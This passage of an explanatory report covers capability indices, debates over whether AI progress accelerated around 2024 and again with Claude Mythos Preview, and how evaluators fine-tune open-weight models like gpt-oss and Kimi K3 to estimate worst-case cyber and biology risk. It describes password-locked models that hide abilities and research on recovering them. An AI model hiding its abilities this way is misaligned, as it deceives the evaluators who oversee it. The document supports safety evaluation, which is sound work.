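Now suppose the stronger model scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope. This benchmark must be three units harder than the first. A third model, tested only on the harder benchmark, scores 50%. It is therefore one unit above the stronger model and four above the weaker one, even though the third and weaker models were never tested on the same benchmark.

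A computer program finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the results at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Slopes vary a lot in practice, so the same percentage gain can be a big advance on one test and a modest one on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles (unrelated to the ARC science questions), has a slope of 0.21. A gap between 88% and 27% would correspond to about 37 ECI points on WeirdML but only 14 on ARC-AGI.

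### Measuring in hours of human work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. With base-2 logarithms, a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

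The time-horizon equation is basically the ECI equation with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. The two measures also agree well. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. A straight line on an ECI chart is then an exponential curve on a time-horizon chart, so the two charts can give people very different ideas of how fast AI is improving.

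### Did AI speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method could detect a change in the rate of progress. They simulated AI capability that grows steadily and then, at some point, starts growing twice as fast. They generated benchmark scores from the simulation, hid the true capabilities, and had a program fit two straight lines to the best models. If the second line was steep enough compared with the first, the program reported an acceleration.

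With a realistic amount of noise, the program detected the doubling within two to three months. Faster accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise in the scores affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long.

The method's weakness is false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the program still reported one 38% of the time on average. If one period in ten contained a doubling and the program caught every one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

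On real data, the program found a break in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the twofold threshold set beforehand.

A later analysis by Epoch AI put the break in the same month, with the frontier rising by 8.3 ECI points per year before it and 15.5 after. The speed-up could be anything from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Even the latest of those dates is before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which many people credit with the acceleration. The estimated date may be too early because the analysis required the two trend lines to meet, so a one-off jump could show up only as a steeper slope.

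Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend, including a single straight line, an exponential, a hyperbola, and two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The two lines didn't have to meet, which allowed for a jump between them. The researchers fitted each trend to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test.

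On three of the four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the upward-curving trends predicted nearly as well, so the comparison can't show whether progress will follow a straight line or keep accelerating.

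The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training models for. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could be hard to see. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning, so the speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work.

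Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores rise by 6 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. In September 2024, the reasoning trend line started 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

AI Impacts' method gives a much bigger figure because it uses only the models that came before the jump. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record rose from 126.2 to 130.0, or 3 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini then scored 136.6. At the old rate, that 6.6-point gain would have taken 2.2 years. It took less than three months, so the jump was about two years of progress. But GPT-4's score could be wrong by four or five points, which is more than the 3.8-point rise used to calculate the old rate.

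The jump was well short of ten years by either calculation. A ten-year threshold is too high for a field moving this fast, because it equals 140 points at 14 points a year, and Claude Fable 5 scores only about 67 points more than the smallest LLaMA. A more useful threshold is based on how far record-setting models usually fall from the trend. Epoch AI's trend reaches about 169 in early December 2026, and 90% of new record-holders released then should score between 165 and 175. A model would have to be more than five months ahead of the trend to score above that range, and one in twenty new record-holders would do so by chance. Smaller jumps can't be distinguished from ordinary variation on this index.

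### How scoring can create or hide a jump

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but the version with 13 billion weights did far better. If abilities could appear like this, the next larger model might gain a dangerous one without warning.

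A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model rated the correct option most likely.

The table shows how all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Six hypothetical models solve multiplication problems with eight-digit answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁸.

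| Model | Digits right (%) | Whole answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.4 |
| B | 60 | 1.7 |
| C | 70 | 5.8 |
| D | 80 | 16.8 |
| E | 90 | 43.0 |
| F | 99 | 92.3 |

Each model's per-digit accuracy is about ten percentage points higher than the previous model's. The first two models still hardly ever get a whole answer right, and model A would most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems. The last two steps together raise the share of fully correct answers by 75 points. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, its improvement looked smooth instead of sudden.

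Giving partial credit makes the change easier to predict but no less real for the user, who can't use a multiplication answer with only seven of its eight digits correct. Flight changed in a similar way. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. AI Impacts calculates that the first nonstop crossing put the speed of sending a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of the previous trend. Anyone who had tracked the range of aircraft could have predicted that crossing.

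Later studies found that scoring was only part of the explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests, models stayed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even under smoother scoring rules. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning small models on a task made the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, which let them predict whether it would emerge in a model trained with up to four times as much computation. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that emergence gradually faded as they gave models more practice at the kind of task in the test. A sudden rise in a score may therefore reflect the scoring rule, a lack of practice or a real threshold, and testers need fine-tuning experiments and partial-credit scoring to tell these apart.

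Scoring can also hide a jump when a model is already near the top of a benchmark. By the ECI equation with α = 1, a model 3 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95.3%, and a model 6 units above it scores 99.8%. That three-unit gain adds less than five points, while a gain of the same size closer to the benchmark's difficulty can raise the score from 27% to 88%. If the answer key is wrong on a few questions, the smaller gain may not show up at all.

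### Are the distances between scores real?

Lewis's deeper objection is that existing measures of AI can all show that one model is better than another, but none can show by how much. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better. To say that one jump was twice as big as another, or that progress has sped up, people need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement.

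Epoch AI says that, at least in theory, going from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that these distances depend on the choice of σ, the curve relating capability to benchmark score. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 99% is a capability gain of 2.6 units, nearly as large as the gain from 27% to 88%. On a straight line, it would be less than a fifth as large as that gain. Lewis notes that a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve does. He accepts that switching curves would leave the broad picture much the same, but the size of any single step between two models could change.

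Time horizons show the problem more starkly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and ten weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes was larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, but it amounted to 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at one doubling every four months. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 gained 5 points and did not set a record, since GPT-5.2 Pro had scored slightly higher two months earlier.

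Lewis also doubts the acceleration of 2024, because the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks came out from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. He estimates that the new benchmarks' slopes average about 1.5 times those of older ones. The ECI equation is supposed to correct for this, but it can only do so if every benchmark follows the same curve.

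METR's tasks may have a similar flaw. They combine very short tasks with much longer ones, and progress seems to speed up at about the point where models had mastered the short ones. Small gains in reliability produce larger gains on long tasks, as with the eight-digit answers. If Lewis is right, the two measures agree about 2024 because they share a distortion, so neither independently confirms the other.

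He calls this evidence far from conclusive, and it fits a real acceleration just as well. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no speed-up, as he would expect, but a year of earlier data is too little to settle the question. His argument is weaker against a jump between two models given the same tests at the same time, since the tests can't have changed in between.

### Which claims about jumps survive?

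Lewis's criticism barely affects catch-up jumps, because they can be measured in calendar time. GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 on the ECI, a level the record first passed in November 2025. Kimi K3 scores 157.3, which the record first passed in March 2026. Switching from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 therefore moved a user forward about three and a half months of frontier progress in a day. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change those dates, because they depend only on which model scored higher. The remaining uncertainty is in the scores. Kimi K3's could be anywhere from about 155 to 160, which would put the March date between December 2025 and April 2026.

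No earlier model has reached the level of a frontier jump, so there is no earlier date to compare it with. One alternative is to measure how long rivals take to match it, though the result comes too late to serve as a warning. On the ECI, the first model from another developer to beat o1-mini was DeepSeek's R1. It came four months later, much sooner than the nine months or two years that the old trends suggest.

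Lewis thinks people can still roughly compare gaps when one is much larger than the other. The United States is clearly closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, even though democracy has no natural unit. Similarly, it can be reasonable to call a new model the biggest advance in years if several very different measures agree, but not to call it 2.3 times the previous one.

He recommends arguing about specific questions where possible, such as whether AI is causing more security breaches or raising the price of cyber insurance. Testing the claim that a model is the first to break into a certain kind of computer network doesn't require a general scale of capability, but it does require a fair comparison, because an older model might have managed it too with the same tools, time and number of attempts.

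## Was Claude Mythos Preview a sudden jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Because the model was so good at breaking into computers, Anthropic offered it only to selected companies and software maintainers. By Anthropic's own measure, the model was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. People disagree over whether this was a one-off jump, the start of faster progress or a result of how Anthropic measured progress.

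### Five months ahead, by Anthropic's count

Anthropic measured the jump with the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both Anthropic's benchmarks and the public ones, so AECI scores don't match the public index.

Up to Opus 4.6, the record among Anthropic's models had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line:

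5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

If Anthropic's index varies about as much as Epoch AI's, that is at the edge of the normal range for a new record-holder. Mythos Preview's score was also unusually uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure its full ability.

Anthropic also estimated how much its progress had sped up. Much as Ho and colleagues had done, it fitted two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models and compared the slopes before and after a chosen breakpoint. The table gives the slopes in AECI points per year.

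| Breakpoint | Rate before | Rate after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The earlier rates differ a little from 13.6 because that figure comes from a separate fit, which Anthropic published nine days later.

The two speed-ups differ so much because the same jump looks steeper when it is spread over less time. Suppose progress continued at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview added 5.8 points on top of that. Spread over the 4.4 months since Opus 4.5, the extra points would raise the rate to about 29 points a year, or 2.2 times the old rate. Spread over the two months since Opus 4.6, they would raise it to about 48, or 3.6 times. Anthropic's ratios differ slightly because its lines also had to fit other models, but they follow the same pattern. The figure of 4.28 depends on a single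 model, because only Mythos Preview comes after the later breakpoint. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

### Was it ahead of everyone else's trend?

Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, so it can't by itself show a jump in the industry's frontier. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an outside estimate that converts Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview to about 161 on Epoch AI's public index, though it says this is probably slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend for the whole industry stood at about 160 in early April. By that comparison, Mythos Preview was almost exactly on trend.

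The estimate reuses Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't an independent test of the model. It does suggest that part of the jump was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which Todd considers plausible.

The choice of benchmarks could also matter. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other long tasks, while the top end of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. Anthropic called benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, and found that the size of the speed-up varied a lot when it changed the data or the method.

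METR's time horizon doesn't show whether Mythos Preview was a sudden jump. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put the model's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from 12 hours to 16 takes a little under two months, which is about how long it took. But 16 hours is only a lower limit. Todd used the AECI score to predict a horizon of about 40 hours, which would have been seven months of progress in two. The longest of METR's tasks takes 30 hours, so they couldn't be used to distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

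### A sharper rise in hacking

The evidence for a jump is stronger in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range: 1 to 5 months). Some people thought the two models were equally good at hacking, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

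The biggest improvement was in exploiting known flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic asked it to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic then built a formal test from those flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed. In that test, Mythos Preview could reliably take control using any of four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

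Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, designed by the UK AI Security Institute. It succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, according to *How good is Mythos?*. As with the eight-digit multiplication answers, counting only complete successes can make steady progress look sudden. If a model's success rate on each step rose from 90% to 97%, the share of attempts in which it completed all 32 steps would rise from about 3% to about 38%.

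It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations that worked with Anthropic or had similar access was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

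### What caused the jump?

Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, and Todd takes this as a sign that it is about five times as large. An unusually large training run would make progress come sooner, but Anthropic couldn't keep increasing the size of its runs that quickly.

Claude Opus 4.7 fits this explanation. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, and it belongs to the smaller Opus line. It scored about one point above the old trend, within the normal margin of error, and about 4.5 points below Mythos Preview. So whatever raised Mythos Preview's score raised Opus 4.7's much less, if at all. But a new method could have produced the same pattern if it worked only in very large models or came too late for Opus 4.7.

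Anthropic attributes the gain to better methods. It interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that people had made the important advances without much help from AI. It kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check these claims or tell how much of the gain came from the model's size.

AI assistance is a weaker explanation for Mythos Preview itself, because Anthropic built it with the help of earlier, less capable models. Todd reports that in February, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive. Their average estimate for Mythos Preview was about four times, but Anthropic calculated that even this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much improvement in productivity.

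Even the fourfold figure is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that the model was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small. Todd cites an estimate that Mythos Preview made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

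Later evidence suggests that AI assistance soon became more important. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, AI coding tools must have more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagreed. Either way, most of that quarter came after Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview.

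A larger model and better human research are therefore the most likely causes of the jump in April. Anthropic may also have been catching up after an earlier lag.

### The trend by December 2026

Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, came out in June and was only modestly better at hacking. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete simulated attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. On that evidence alone, Mythos Preview could have been a single large step followed by ordinary progress.

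In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. METR's calculation included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

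A single jump is hard to fit to the data once the unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace, but argues that the newer models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

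The new trend rises by about 29 points a year. If it began in October 2025, it would have been roughly seven points above the old trend by early April. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, so it would have been close to the new one. Opus 4.7 would then have been well below the new trend, although Anthropic already had a stronger model. Mythos Preview may have been both a jump and an early sign of faster progress.

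METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. This counts against larger training runs explaining the whole year's acceleration, but it doesn't rule out an unusually large run for Mythos Preview. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though METR considered this figure very uncertain. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when some of the work on Mythos Preview was presumably under way.

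The doubling is also uncertain. METR said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers well-defined tasks with easily checked answers, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Readers also have to take much of the analysis on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

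### What a copy would have been worth

Anyone who obtained the Mythos Preview weights in April 2026 and had the hardware to run them would have gained the whole advance at once, even if Anthropic had built it gradually. The gain would have been about eight AECI points, or seven months of progress at Anthropic's old rate, for someone who had been using Opus 4.6, and probably more for someone with only open-weight models.

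They could also have used the model's hacking skills unmonitored, and Anthropic could not have cut off their access, whereas it could cut off the people who got in through a vendor that month.

The thief's lead in general capability over people with open-weight models would have shrunk quickly. Kimi K3, which anyone could download from July, scores about four points below the estimate for Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. That gap is a little over three months of progress at the industry's current pace. The thief's lead in hacking might have lasted longer.

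Anthropic still treats the methods behind the model, which are not in the weights, as worth protecting. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report by saying that revealing the causes of the acceleration "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". If one or two short ideas explain most of the jump, a rival with enough chips could use them in its next model. But Anthropic describes most AI progress as a long series of small fixes, and a rival would have to copy many of them to get the same result.

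## How do evaluators test what a model could become after release?

A company's last chance to test a model while it still controls the weights is before it publishes them. Other people can then keep training their copies for years, using methods that nobody knew on release day. In September 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 26.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam when Muennighoff and colleagues tested it. Four months later, DeepSeek published a fine-tuned version of the same pretrained model that scored 72.6%. Evaluators who tested only Alibaba's release would have badly underestimated how well the pretrained model could soon perform with different fine-tuning.

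Earlier safety tests missed even more. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of recent open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. But removing an open-weight model's safeguards is cheap and easy, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), so a high refusal rate is little reassurance.

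Evaluators fine-tune the model to be as good as possible at the dangerous skill, as an attacker would, and then measure that skill. The result is an estimate of how capable someone with similar expertise, data and money could make the model after release.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and their colleagues at the company fine-tuned it in biology and cybersecurity to test whether it could reach the level that OpenAI's safety rules call High. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The rules also cover AI self-improvement, but the team left out that domain because the model was far from High in it and a little more fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that.

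The imagined attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The team gave this attacker a big advantage by using OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods. It made one version of the model that no longer refused requests, and others that it also trained in a single domain. It trained the model for biology on specialist tasks with a web browser, and for cybersecurity on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

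The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that did worse than o3 should be below High too. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes such comparisons as a common way to show that a new model is safe enough.

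The table shows how the model trained for biology did on OpenAI's four tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Lower | No clear difference |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Lower | Clearly higher |

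SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology.

Testing only the released model can mislead. On the long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after training it beat the human expert baseline of 20%. It still fell short of the experts at finding protocol errors after training aimed at that skill.

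Training for cybersecurity helped very little. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser helped in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these skills before the experiment.

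The team tried several other ways of raising the cybersecurity scores, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help more, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failures on somebody else's network would probably attract attention.

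OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after fine-tuning.

### What the study left open

Outsiders can't tell how close the model came to High, because OpenAI didn't publish the scores that would have counted as High. METR (2025) reviewed the study's method and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

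This matters because o3 was already close to the High threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests METR considered, so the case for rating it below High depended heavily on the fourth, which was about protocol errors. An early version of that test had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran it after fixing the problem. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, weeks before it released gpt-oss.

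METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's tally was eight. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, which left time to improve the experiment but not to redesign it.

An attacker could go further than the one OpenAI imagined by spending more or by building on somebody else's work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. Anyone who downloaded them would benefit from the start-up's spending. OpenAI's definition of the attacker excluded this case. Attackers also need less skill than before. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI coding assistants are reducing the time and computational expertise needed to fine-tune a specialised biology model.

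Better training data might also change the results. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets, and their cybersecurity examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't add back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The filtering seemed to have had little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on about twice as much biology data. The team took this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much quickly from more pretraining on biology, but it also listed such pretraining among the methods that might work better than its own.

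O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, found that filtering removed a lot of knowledge from their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the details of the filter. Evaluators can only find out how well filtering worked by testing each model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a framework that uses fine-tuning to check whether filtered knowledge can be recovered.

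The study's design probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the team fine-tuned its own model but not the other open-weight models. With the same training, those models might have closed some or all of the gap in biology.

### Checking the method with hidden abilities

A low score after fine-tuning may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator's training failed to bring it out. Researchers can check a training method by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether the method brings it out.

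Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 with what they called password-locked models. They trained a model to solve problems as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and measured how much of the ability came back:

share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

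Suppose a model scores 60% with the password and 10% without it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 55%, it has recovered 45 of the 50 missing points, or 90%.

Fine-tuning on a few good worked solutions was often enough to recover the whole ability. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem could also unlock others, including some the team had locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the answers, often worked too, but was less dependable. It can reward the answers that a model imitating a weak one still gets right, but it would have nothing to reward if the model never made a serious attempt.

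In 2025 Felix Hofstätter and colleagues built locked models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover than those in earlier work. Clever prompts could still bring out the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. The researchers recommended that evaluators fine-tune models whenever possible. The same year, Zora Che and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks that alter a model's weights or internal activity gave a conservative estimate of how well new prompt-based attacks would work. A fine-tuning test can therefore cover some methods the evaluator hasn't tried.

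In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published the results of a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, some of which had hidden abilities, and the other team couldn't reliably tell which ones they were. Fine-tuning on a single correct solution consistently restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement is poor evidence that a model had a hidden ability. This matters much less to an evaluator testing what the weights could do after release, because an attacker would get the improvement in either case.

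These experiments probably make fine-tuning look more reliable than it would be on a dangerous skill. The researchers had correct solutions to train on, but no human could supply them for a task beyond human experts. The researchers had also added the locks by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may undo a recent lock more easily than it brings out an ability the model has never used. Experiments with hidden abilities also can't measure new abilities that a later recipe might add.

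### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

Few developers follow the testing practices that researchers recommend for open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family was tested using all four approaches the paper proposes, and most were tested using none.

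Government institutes have filled part of the gap, mainly by testing models in their released form. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model on par with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking. Z.ai had published no hacking results of its own.

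CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but tested the model with its built-in safeguards in place. The safeguards probably made little difference to the hacking results, since the model never refused the tasks that involved building a working attack. In biology, CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. CAISI describes its misuse results as a lower bound because they cover only what a user can get by prompting.

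The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights. On a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for each stage of an attack. K3 never reached the last stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 on average.

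The institutes also tested models on the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. On average, GLM-5.2 got to step 11, K3 to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders and had a deliberate way in, so a real company would be harder to attack.

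Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran its own copy of K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve a task in CyScenarioBench, the set of complete simulated attacks. Closed models had first done so only a few months before. K3 solved no tasks in a harder set that involved looking for unknown flaws in real software. UK AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

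Neither account of K3 mentions fine-tuning the model before testing it. The results are therefore a lower bound on what K3 can do, and fine-tuning could narrow its gap with closed models without a new release. If all 32 steps of the network attack were equally hard and independent, K3 could match the two most reliable closed models by raising its success rate per step from about 93% to 98% or 99%. Reinforcement learning might produce that improvement, but the gpt-oss study is evidence against it, because more training for hacking barely improved a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

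Cost may partly explain why evaluators don't fine-tune such large models. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, and gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion. The same amount of training would therefore take roughly 20 times as much arithmetic, so an experiment that costs $1 million with gpt-oss-120b would cost about $20 million with K3. That cost would also stop most attackers, at least until computing gets cheaper or somebody publishes a fine-tuned version.

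### How large should the safety margin be?

Even evaluators who fine-tune a model before testing it can use only the methods available at the time. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, points out that later improvements in fine-tuning and tools make today's test results hard to interpret. One answer is to require a safety margin, meaning that the model must score far enough below the danger threshold that future fine-tuning recipes would not push it over.

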